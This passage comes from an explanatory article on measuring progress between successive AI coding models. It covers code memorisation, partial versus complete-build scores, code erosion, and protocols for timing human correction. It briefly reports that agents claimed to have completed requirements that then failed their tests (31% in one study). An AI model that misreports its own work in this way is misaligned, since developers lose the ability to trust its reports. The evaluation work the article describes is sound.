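which is the share of the generated sequences that also appear in the original. A value near 100% means that the agent reproduced the original almost word for word.

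The highest containment on any task was 33% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% on 24 of the 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. The newer model reproduced far more of the original code, which could make progress look larger than it was.

Copying appears to have had little effect on the scores. Opus 4.8's solve rate was only 5.3 points higher on the 24 tasks with high containment than on the other tasks. If that difference came entirely from memory, it would have raised the overall score by 24/186 × 5.3, or about 0.7 points. Even if Opus 4.8 had solved all 24 by copying and would otherwise have failed them, they would account for less than 13 of the 29.3 points it gained over Opus 4.6. Containment exceeded 50% on 25 tasks for Opus 5, only one more than for Opus 4.8, so copying can hardly explain its further gain of 15.8 points.

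The improvements in OpenAI's and Google's models are even harder to attribute to copying. Containment never exceeded 23% for GPT-5.5, 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol or 32% for either Gemini model, although this measure can't detect a design that the model remembered.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues also repeated the ProgramBench test, but required agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models. This would make sense if Claude models relied more on remembered code. But the rule also pushed many agents towards Python, which may have suited the GPT models better.

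### How improvement varies with program size

In the first MirrorCode results, every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as the utility uuid, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Leading models from a year earlier could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The year's improvement must therefore have been mostly on mid-sized programs. On ProgramBench too, all the models did better on small command-line tools and made little progress on FFmpeg or the programming language PHP.

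Size matters less on E2E-SWE, where Ding and colleagues found no strong relationship between how much code an agent wrote and whether it solved the task. One likely reason is that the specifications cover only a project's important features, so a task based on a large repository may not require a large program. How much a program must do is probably a better guide to difficulty than the length of the original code.

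Zero2Repo supports this. It groups its tests into modules, and the number of modules roughly indicates how much behaviour a task involves. Of the 18 combinations of model and harness, 8 to 17 solved each of the four tasks with four or five modules, while 0 to 7 solved each of the four tasks with eleven or more.

The two DeepSeek models show what can happen on the biggest tasks when the newer model is better but still can't finish. All five of the extra tasks that V4.1 Flash solved had ten modules or fewer. These are the shares of tests that the two models passed on the four tasks with more:

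| Task | Modules | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client for storing large files | 18 | 53.6% | 89.0% |
| Framework for command-line programs | 14 | 86.3% | 98.9% |
| Memory system for agents | 11 | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Navigation filter | 11 | 54.7% | 76.9% |

Neither model solved any of the four largest tasks, so the benchmark's official measure shows no improvement on them. But the newer model's programs worked much better. On the file-storage client, its program failed 11% of the tests, compared with 46% for the older model's. Counting only fully solved tasks can therefore hide a lot of progress on large programs.

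The strongest current agents, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, each solved three of the four tasks, all except the navigation filter. Two of the three come from well-known projects that the models have probably seen, so the result may somewhat overstate their ability. Fable 5.1's score on ProgramBench also suggests that newer models are starting to complete programs that no model completed in May. MirrorCode's first results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show which programs are still too large for today's agents.

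## How the choice of score changes the size of the improvement

On the four largest tasks in Zero2Repo, DeepSeek's newer model completed no more builds than the older one, although its test pass rate was 35 percentage points higher on one of them. Conversely, a model that passes only slightly more tests than its predecessor can complete builds several times as often.

### From single requirements to complete builds

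Suppose a model meets each requirement of an application with probability p, and its success on one requirement doesn't affect its chances on the others. It then meets two given requirements with probability p × p, and all n of them with probability

P(complete build) = pⁿ.

Under the same assumptions, the average partial score is just p. For the thirty tests of the invented room-booking application, this gives:

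| Chance of passing each test | Average failures per build | Builds with at most two failures | Complete builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 41% | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 81% | 21% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 99.7% | 74% |

If a new model raises p from 95% to 99%, the developer can truthfully report that the partial score rose by 4 percentage points, that the average build has a fifth as many failures, or that complete builds are about three and a half times as common. All three describe the same change, but they will give readers very different ideas of how much the model improved.

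By contrast, when p rises from 80% to 90%, the number of failures halves but complete builds remain rare. A developer who counts only complete builds would see almost no improvement for several releases and then a sudden jump. That jump may be part of what Willison noticed, and it can occur without a jump in the model's underlying ability.

A score that tolerates a few failures makes its largest gains earlier. Between 90% and 95%, the share of builds with at most two failures rises by 40 points and the share of complete builds by 17. Between 98% and 99%, the first share rises by 2 points and the second by 19. ProgramBench's count of programs that pass at least 95% of the tests also tolerates a few failures.

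The number of requirements matters as much as p, as the comparison of E2E-SWE with ProgramBench showed. When p is close to 1, pⁿ is approximately e^(−n(1−p)), where n(1−p) is the average number of failures per build. A model therefore has to halve its failure rate to keep the same chance of a complete build when the number of requirements doubles. For an even chance, p must be about 97.7% with 30 requirements and 99.8% with 300. Two benchmarks can show the same model's sharp improvement at different times just because one has larger tasks.

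### What happens when failures are not independent

In real software, one fault can cause many test failures, as with Zeeter's sign-up page. Suppose nine of ten room-booking builds pass every test and the tenth passes none because its login is broken. The average partial score and the share of complete builds are both 90%, although the formula predicts that only 4% of builds would be complete. If each of the ten builds instead fails three of its 30 tests, the average is still 90% but no build is complete.

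The average alone therefore only limits how common complete builds can be. Let A be the average partial score and C the share of complete builds. Every incomplete build fails at least one of the n tests, and at worst it fails all of them, so

1 − n(1 − A) ≤ C ≤ A.

If builds are scored on thirty tests and pass 99% of them on average, between 70% and 99% of the builds pass every test. If the average is 90%, that share can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, so the average gives little basis for estimating how many builds are complete.

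Clustering makes complete builds more common than the formula predicts, but a requirement that the model always misses makes them less common. A model might pass 29 of the 30 tests every time but always fail the last because it lets users cancel past bookings. Its average would be 96.7%, and the formula would predict that 36% of its builds are complete, but none would be. A successor that fixed only this error would gain 3.3 points on the partial score, and its share of complete builds would rise from 0% to 100%.

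### Co-Design Bench

Co-Design Bench, which researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities released in October 2026, gives both scores for the same models and tasks. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), an Arabic news report, the researchers collected 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions. They focused on cases where users had visibly struggled with an agent, for example by rephrasing a request several times or undoing its changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these cases and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, an average of 8.5 per task.

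Each task changes an existing application, so the agents aren't building from nothing. An automated evaluator checks the result in a browser and in the code, and a second evaluator challenges favourable verdicts to catch features that only look finished. The last column below applies the formula to each model's average, assuming that every task has 8.5 criteria:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with all criteria met | Formula's prediction |
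|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% | 0.3% |

Every model completed at least five times as many tasks as the formula predicts. Clustered failures are one likely reason, and variation among the tasks is another. If half the tasks had 3 criteria and half had 14, the formula would predict 17% for GPT-6 Astra, even with independent failures. Tasks also vary in difficulty: GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of the small edits but only 17.9% of the changes that required coordinated work across a whole repository. The benchmark therefore shows that the formula underestimates how many tasks models complete, but not how much of the error comes from clustering.

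The choice of score also changes the gap between models. GPT-6 Astra met 1.4 times as many criteria as Grok 4.6 and completed four times as many tasks. Both ratios are correct, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much successive releases improve.

For successive releases, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.3% of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 18.3%. That is roughly 28 tasks against 50, a gain of 8.0 points with a 95% margin of about 6. Two benchmarks from earlier sections tested the same pair:

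| Benchmark and score | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Points gained | Successes multiplied by | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench, workflows passed | 82.7% | 88.4% | 5.7 | 1.07 | 33% |
| E2E-SWE, complete builds | 51.9% | 67.7% | 15.8 | 1.30 | 33% |
| Co-Design Bench, completed tasks | 10.3% | 18.3% | 8.0 | 1.78 | 9% |

The improvement in points is largest on E2E-SWE. The improvement as a multiple of the old success rate is largest on Co-Design Bench, where Opus 5 also removed by far the smallest share of failures. The same gain in points produces a larger multiple when the starting score is low and a larger percentage of failures removed when it is high. Reports of any of these figures should include the two original scores.

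The researchers deliberately favoured difficult requests for Co-Design Bench, and the agents got no corrections from a user along the way, as the French technology site menow.fr points out. The low completion rates therefore don't mean that agents fail three-quarters of ordinary requests. The selection could also exaggerate the gain from one release to the next. If an older Claude model handled many of the original sessions, the researchers would have picked out the requests that it was bad at. The harness also affects scores here. AI Founders' *Your Coding Agent Is 70% Done and 26% Finished* (2026) reports that changing it moved one model's score from 56% to 75%.

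The gap between the two scores is even wider in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which simulates a company where agents have to gather requirements from 26 colleagues before changing the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra and another model the complete requirements at the start raised their partial scores by about 16 points but did not change the share of assignments they completed.

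The extra information helped the agents get closer to a finished product, but not close enough to show up in the complete score. With thirty independent requirements, raising p, the chance of meeting each one, from 63% to 79% would still leave fewer than one build in a thousand complete.

### SlopCodeBench and the quality of the code

Both scores depend only on how the finished program behaves, not on how its code is written. Two room-booking applications can pass all thirty tests even if one has a single function that checks for overlapping bookings and the other has four slightly different copies of that check. If the company then wants a ten-minute gap between meetings, somebody has to find and change all four copies in the second application.

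*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep extending their own code. It has 36 problems, each divided into 3 to 8 stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. The agent starts with an empty workspace and writes a program for the first specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more programming languages, so an agent that wrote the first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite.

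Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways:

- The *core* score counts a checkpoint if the program passes the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows.
- The *isolated* score also requires it to pass the checkpoint's tests of error handling and less obvious cases.
- The *strict* score requires all of these and every test from earlier checkpoints.

Suppose the first version of the room-booking application wrongly rejects a meeting that starts just as another ends, and the agent never fixes this. Every later checkpoint then fails under strict scoring, even if weekly bookings and the monthly report work. Isolated scoring counts the fault only once, unless a later checkpoint tests the same rule.

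The results for successive models, each running in its developer's own harness, were:

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 21.9% | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
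| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 23.5% | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |

Opus 4.6 clearly improved on Opus 4.5 by the core score, passing the core tests at 19 more checkpoints, but it barely improved by the strict score, passing only one more. Opus 4.7 then did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on both scores, although it strictly passed at least one checkpoint on 36% of the problems, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

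Small differences in this table mean little, because Orlanski and colleagues report each model's best run and one checkpoint changes a score by half a point. Newer releases have replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

The last two columns describe the code itself. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how far the program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. Its calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every "if" the agent adds. Each function gets a mass,

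mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If the room-booking application had one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, its mass would be 200. Ten small functions of 25 lines with complexity 4 would have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together, so the erosion would be 50%.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches separately for each of seven options instead of writing one shared helper.

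Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people. These averaged 34% erosion and 19% verbosity, compared with 68% and 44% for the agents' code. The agents' code also deteriorated several times faster per step, but that comparison is rather unfair, because a checkpoint adds a set of features while a human commit may change only a few lines.

It is less clear that this deterioration caused the agents to fail. When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. Its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, although it should have risen if tangled code had been the main obstacle at later checkpoints. The other two models' strict scores didn't improve either. Perhaps eight checkpoints are too few for tidy code to help, or perhaps erosion and verbosity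 don't capture what makes code hard to extend. Better test scores don't guarantee cleaner code, at least by these two measures. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the core score rose by 8 points while erosion and verbosity got slightly worse, though all three improved from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5.

### Which score answers which question

The partial score is usually best for tracking progress from one model to the next, especially on software that no model can yet finish. But it depends on how the tester divides the requirements. Suppose the older model passes 20 of the 30 room-booking tests and the newer one passes 28, a difference of 27 points. If the tester adds ten easy tests that both models pass, such as whether each page opens, the difference shrinks to 20 points, although neither program has changed. The partial score also gives a misspelt column heading the same weight as a double booking.

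The complete score matters more when nobody will check the software for remaining faults before it runs. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the tests. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements agents reported as completed failed their tests. But the complete score is also more sensitive to mistakes in the tests. If one test in thirty is wrong, a perfect build's partial score falls by about 3 points, while its complete score falls from 100% to zero.

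A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which faults would make the software unacceptable. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes a benchmark that does this in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution passes if it meets every criterion that a project's maintainer would treat as a hard stop in code review, and the benchmark reports a separate score alongside the pass rate. For the room-booking application, double bookings and lost data would be hard stops, but the wording of an error message wouldn't.

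If a team expects to keep changing the software, it also needs evidence about the code. Erosion and verbosity can help a reviewer find the worst parts. In a more direct test, similar to ViBench 2.0, the team asks each model to add weekly bookings to its own application, then reruns the original thirty tests along with the new ones.

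## Measuring the human correction that remains

Neither the partial score nor the number of complete builds shows how long a person needs to finish the software. Suppose a build of the room-booking application fails three of its thirty tests. The developer may repair it in ten minutes if all three failures come from one misspelt setting, but the repair could take two days if they come from an intermittent fault.

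Testers can measure the correction that remains by counting follow-up prompts, interventions, defects or lines edited by hand, or by timing the person doing the work. Timing is usually the best choice, although it takes the most care.

### Why prompts, lines and defects are poor measures

A *follow-up prompt* is a message asking the agent to change what it has delivered. An *intervention* is any occasion when a person steps in, including while the agent is still working. Both are easy to count, and so are the lines that a developer edits by hand. But as this invented repair log shows, such counts may have little to do with the time spent:

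| Repair | Follow-up prompts | Lines edited by hand | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ten misspelt labels | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Make cancelled bookings free the room | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Delete an unused copy of the booking page | 0 | 400 | 2 |
| Stop bookings moving by an hour when the clocks change | 0 | 1 | 420 |

One prompt was enough for ten repairs. Another repair changed only one line but took a whole day, because the developer first had to work out that the fault affects only bookings made before the clocks change for dates after the change.

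Real projects show the same problem. Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, tested programming editors with built-in coding agents. When a build failed their checks, they listed every error in one corrective prompt. For one editor with a newer model, their averages imply six errors across three builds but only one corrective prompt. They also observed that some prompts take more work than others. A developer can forward an error message, but if a button does nothing, they have to investigate before they can describe the fault usefully.

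Many prompts to a coding agent don't correct its mistakes. Amyot (2026), in *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI*, analysed 317 requests to Claude Code from a ten-week project and found that only 57 (18%) corrected a mistake by the agent. Another 51 were short answers, approvals or changes of direction, such as telling the agent to continue. Counting every prompt as a correction would have overstated the number of corrections more than fivefold. A keyword search failed to detect the corrections, so somebody has to read each prompt in context, or have a language model do so and check a sample of its labels, as Amyot did.

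Counting edited lines leaves out the time people spend reading. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) uses edit distance as a proxy for human effort. Edit distance is the number of characters somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the code into another. Of 595 code changes, 214 contained only the model's edits, so their human edit distance was zero, however long developers spent checking them.

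A quick correction can also produce a large edit count, as when a developer removes a long suggestion. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analyses 53,600 edits to code suggested by AI and finds that developers mostly kept a suggestion nearly unchanged or removed it entirely.

A count of defects, like the partial score, ignores how serious each fault is. It also depends on how long the reviewer keeps looking. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an agent that checked a large program against a frozen specification 17 times and made 116 corrections. The first three rounds produced 10, 12 and 9 corrections, and the fourth produced 21. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have counted only 31 of the 116. Earlier corrections may have caused some of the later faults, which is another reason not to treat the first count as final.

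*Time to acceptance* avoids most of these problems. It is the human working time from first delivery until the software passes every acceptance test and the reviewer accepts it. This includes time spent reading, testing and looking for faults, so even a flawless build has a time to acceptance above zero.

Some repair times are software estimates rather than measurements of people's work. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports an average effort to fix of 3.75 minutes for a model's code and 7.20 minutes for human-written code on one group of problems. SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, calculated those times, and nobody made the repairs. A scan also couldn't detect that the room-booking code lacked the monthly report the company had asked for.

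Even with a stopwatch, the tester has to decide what counts as working time. Amyot reconstructed about 65 hours of activity from session records by leaving out gaps of more than ten minutes. This rule is easy to apply, but it would exclude twenty minutes that a developer spent reading code. It is usually better for the reviewer to record working time directly and list time spent waiting for the agent separately, since some developers use that time for other work.

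### A protocol for timing correction

Before the first run, the tester should choose the reviewers, the acceptance rule, the time limit and the way repairs will proceed. The correction itself then follows these steps:

1. **Freeze the first delivery.** Save a read-only copy as soon as the agent submits the application, and make all repairs in a second copy. Otherwise a quick fix during installation can disappear from the record.
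2. **Give the second copy to someone who doesn't know which model built it.** The reviewer starts timing, installs the application, runs the thirty tests and checks the general expectations in the specification.
3. **Log each correction by type and minutes.** The log separates defects from clarifications and changes of mind, and includes the time spent finding the fault, repairing it and testing again. Review time that uncovers no fault gets its own entry.
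4. **Use the same repair method for every build.** For example, the reviewer might list all known faults in one prompt per round, and edit the code by hand only when the agent has failed twice to repair a fault.
5. **Stop at acceptance or at the limit.** A limit of eight working hours would suit the room-booking application. Acceptance requires all thirty tests to pass, so a reviewer can't shorten the time simply by checking less carefully.
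6. **Keep abandoned builds in the results.** Record each one as "not accepted within eight hours" instead of deleting it or leaving its time blank.

The second step keeps reviewers' expectations from affecting the result. A developer who expects the newer model to do well may look less hard for faults, or forgive one they would have counted against the older model. Marceca and colleagues observed that agents often leave notes about their work, so the tester should remove any that name the model or the tool.

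METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to judge code without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. METR acknowledges that the maintainers could still have guessed in some cases from the code's style.

The fourth step also requires choosing which agent makes the repairs. If each model repairs its own build, the comparison includes how well the model responds to criticism, which matters to a developer deciding whether to switch. If one agent repairs both builds, the comparison depends more on the quality of the first deliveries. Using one agent also makes it easier to keep the reviewer from recognising the models, since talking to an agent can reveal a lot about it. If the models do their own repairs, someone else can pass along the reviewer's prompts to help hide which model is which.

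### Why abandoned builds have to count

Suppose each model builds the room-booking application five times, and the reviewers stop after eight hours. These invented results show what happens if the tester drops the builds that nobody managed to finish:

| Model | Hours to acceptance | Mean without abandoned builds | Median of all five | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2, 3, and three abandoned at 8 | 2.5 h | More than 8 h | 2 of 5 |
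| Newer | 2, 3, 5, 6, and one abandoned at 8 | 4 h | 5 h | 4 of 5 |

Excluding abandoned builds makes the newer model appear to need more correction than the older one, but only because people finished two builds with it that would probably have been hopeless with the older model.

Statisticians call the times for abandoned builds *censored* because the tester knows only that each would have exceeded eight hours. Entering them as exactly eight hours would make the average too low. The tester can instead report the median, or the share of builds that reviewers accepted within two, four and eight hours. The tester can also report the total time spent per accepted application, including the hours spent on abandoned builds. In the example, that is 14.5 hours with the older model and 6 with the newer one.

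A build that a reviewer abandons as hopeless after three hours should still count as not accepted within eight hours. Standard methods for censored data can handle different stopping times, but they usually assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how much work remains. That assumption is false when the reviewer stops because so much work remains.

### The reviewer learns from the first build

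A reviewer who has already repaired one room-booking build knows to try a booking across a clock change in the second, so a fault that took a day to find the first time may take ten minutes. If the newer model's build always comes second, the newer model looks better than it is.

One remedy is to give each build to a different reviewer who has never seen the product. But then differences between the reviewers could look like differences between the models, so the tester needs several reviewers per model, assigned at random.

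With only two reviewers, it is more efficient for both to repair both builds, in opposite orders. Here is an invented example:

| Reviewer | First repair | Second repair | Newer model's time ÷ older model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older model's build, 5 h | Newer model's build, 1.5 h | 0.30 |
| B | Newer model's build, 2.4 h | Older model's build, 4 h | 0.60 |

Reviewer A alone would report 70% less correction with the newer model, and reviewer B alone would report 40% less. Let q be the ratio of the newer model's time to the older model's when learning plays no part, and let r be the factor by which experience shortens the second repair. Then

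A's ratio = r × q  and  B's ratio = q ÷ r.

Multiplying the two ratios removes r, so

q = √(0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.42.

The newer model's build therefore needs about 58% less correction. The figures also give an r of about 0.71, so experience with the first build shortened the second repair by about 29%. A general difference in speed between the reviewers doesn't affect these estimates, because each ratio compares times from the same person.

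The calculation assumes that reviewers learn the same amount about the product from repairing either build, but someone who repairs a badly broken build probably learns more than someone who repairs a nearly complete one. With only two reviewers, one unlucky day could also distort the result. With more reviewers, the tester can randomize the order in which each person repairs the builds and check whether the results agree.

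METR tested for a similar effect because its maintainers saw several models' solutions to the same problem. It found no evidence that having seen a problem before made them more or less likely to accept a solution. This is reassuring about accept-or-reject decisions, but reviewers probably learn more from repairing software than from judging it.

A developer who repairs one build a year after the other will have forgotten some details of the first, but will also have had another year's practice with coding agents. Having a newcomer repair both builds would reduce the difference in practice, but the order of the repairs could still affect the result, so a second newcomer should repair them in the opposite order.

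### One saving, several percentages

Suppose that building the invented application entirely by hand would take 40 hours. A developer spends 5 hours prompting and editing to repair the older model's build, and 1.5 hours on the newer model's. If H is the time to build by hand and C is the correction time, then

share of work saved = 1 − C ÷ H.

The developer left out a two-hour review that either build needs. Adding it changes the figures as follows:

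| | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction without review | 5 h | 1.5 h | 70% less |
| Share of the 40 hours saved | 87.5% | 96.3% | 8.8 points more |
| Correction with a two-hour review | 7 h | 3.5 h | 50% less |
| Share of the 40 hours saved | 82.5% | 91.3% | 8.8 points more |

The newer model saves 3.5 hours of correction whether or not the two-hour review is counted. Counting the review makes that saving a smaller percentage of the correction time, but it lowers both models' shares of work saved by five points, so the gap between them stays the same. Even a flawless build would still need the review, so future models could cut the older model's correction time by at most 71%.

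Which figure matters depends on how the developer works. Someone who needs one application saves 3.5 hours with the newer model, a small part of the original 40. But someone who spends a 35-hour week finishing such applications could complete ten with the newer model instead of five with the older one. Leaving review time out of the estimate would give 23 instead of 7 and greatly overstate the improvement.

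A figure like the 40 hours is usually an estimate, since few people build the application by hand to check. The estimate for gotree ranged from 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer would have needed to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex. This is practical for so many changes, but the results are still estimates. If the room-booking application could take from 20 to 80 hours by hand, the older model saves between 75% and 94% of the work, not counting review, and the newer model saves between 92.5% and 98%. The 70% reduction in correction doesn't depend on this estimate, so the hours of correction are the safer figure to report.

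### A timed comparison of two Claude models

Few studies measure how long people spend correcting the work of successive models on one fixed specification. Marceca and colleagues did this on a small scale. They used agents in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf to build a web application for creating, editing and searching notes, first with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in April 2025 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026.

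They kept the written requirements, the programming framework and the checks the same. For each build, they installed the application, tested its pages by hand, ran scripts against the server, checked that the data survived a restart, ran the tests that the agent had written and inspected the folder structure. They sent any errors back to the agent and repeated the checks, with a limit of ten rounds that no build reached. These are the averages per build, with times in minutes and seconds:

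| Tool | Human time, Sonnet 3.5 | Human time, Sonnet 4.5 | Corrective prompts, Sonnet 3.5 | Corrective prompts, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 14:00 | 3:51 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Cursor | 19:05 | 5:50 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Windsurf | 15:37 | 4:30 | 3.33 | 0 |

Across the three tools, the average human time fell by 71%, from about 16 minutes to under 5. Nearly all of this reduction appears to come from people repeating the checks fewer times. A build that needs two corrective prompts goes through the checks three times. If the recorded time covers every round, one round of checks took an average of 4 minutes 25 seconds with the older model and 4 minutes 15 seconds with the newer one.

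With Copilot and Windsurf, the newer model's builds needed no correction, but checking each one still took about four minutes. A later model could therefore hardly reduce the human time further unless people checked its work less thoroughly or more efficiently. The time per round also stayed steady, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reviewers' growing experience didn't cause much of the improvement.

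The model may not account for the whole 71%. The tools also received updates between the two experiments, and Marceca and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect both kinds of progress. They do not report hiding from the reviewers which model was used. The number of builds is also unclear. The study's total of 48 leaves only three for Sonnet 4.5 across all tools, but an average of 0.33 prompts for one tool would require at least three builds with that tool alone.

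Part of the improvement may have been in the tests rather than the application. The requirements included an automated test suite, and faults in the tests the agents wrote made up 49.6% of all errors across the whole study. With Sonnet 4.5, the note application's tests covered at least 95% of the server code, up from between 48% and 64%. Someone who only used the application to keep notes might have noticed a smaller difference between the two models.

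The result is also limited to a simple application and two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Marceca and colleagues tested Sonnet 3.5 on four other applications but did not repeat those tests with Sonnet 4.5. One of these applications, a system that runs queued jobs in the background, has a more complicated design and took up to 19 minutes of human time. Repeating that test might have shown whether the newer model's advantage extends to harder work.

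### Code that passes the tests but still needs work

Two METR studies examine the work that remains after an agent's code passes its tests. They involve changes to existing open-source projects, not whole applications, but they give some idea of what tests can miss.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects.

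METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each change acceptable. For the four changes that passed all the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, or about a third of the time such a task took from scratch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or inadequate documentation, and three had problems with formatting or data types. One had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed.

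METR calls these minutes very rough estimates, and nobody timed the repairs. The projects also have unusually high standards. A company that wants a small room-booking tool might accept code without full documentation, which would leave less work to do. METR used one model in one simple harness, so the study shows how much work remained at that time but not how quickly it was shrinking.

METR's 2026 follow-up compares successive models. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models worked on the same 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, and the maintainers received the same instructions for every model. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

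The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Since maintainers reject even some human-written changes, a developer timing correction can't treat a reviewer's acceptance as a fixed endpoint. Two reviewers could record very different times because one insists on tidier code.

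The adjusted acceptance rate also improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). If this difference is real, test scores exaggerate how fast the remaining work is shrinking. But the difference falls to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only the models that led the benchmark at their release. METR considers the evidence for a difference weak, and the estimate is too uncertain to use as a correction factor.

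An acceptance rate can also miss progress that would show up in the time needed to get a change accepted. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that the maintainers would merge barely rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now had poor code quality as their only fault. Cleaning up working code is usually quicker than debugging broken code, so the time to acceptance probably fell. METR did not let the agents respond to feedback, but it suggests a future study that times the whole process up to a finished change.

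### Interventions in everyday use

Companies that make coding agents can count how often people step in during ordinary work. These counts cover far more tasks than any controlled study, but successive models don't get the same tasks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The tasks, the models, the version of Claude Code and the people using it could all have changed during that time. The ratings of task difficulty and success also came from Claude.

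The drop of 39% could therefore have several causes besides a better model. Staff may have used Claude Code for a larger share of easy tasks, or split their work into more, shorter sessions. The improvement on the hardest tasks doesn't rule this out, because the intervention figure appears to cover sessions of every difficulty. Staff may also have trusted the agent more or checked its work less closely. If somebody misses a fault in December that they would have caught in August, the number of interventions falls even though the software is worse.

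In Anthropic's data on its wider user base, habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. People apparently move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The number of interventions can therefore rise or fall as users gain experience, even if the model stays the same.

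People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed the requirements in 5%. Only some of these interruptions would count as defects in a repair log for the room-booking application.

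OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a comparable figure for the company's research staff. It reports that, in the six months before September 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier assessed the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The estimated time range is the only condition that resembles a control, as the tasks, users, models and tools all varied.

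This figure doesn't show how much correction the tasks needed, because a one-line reply and an afternoon of debugging count the same. Counting only successful tasks also leaves out cases where somebody intervened repeatedly and then gave up, which is the same mistake as dropping abandoned builds from a timed comparison.

Changes in the tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents more complex work and that success rates generally rose from January to July. If people give a better model harder tasks, they may intervene as often as before even though the old tasks now need much less help. A company could test for this by keeping a sample of old tasks and having people who have never seen them correct each new model's work to the same standard.

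## What repeating one project with each new model has shown

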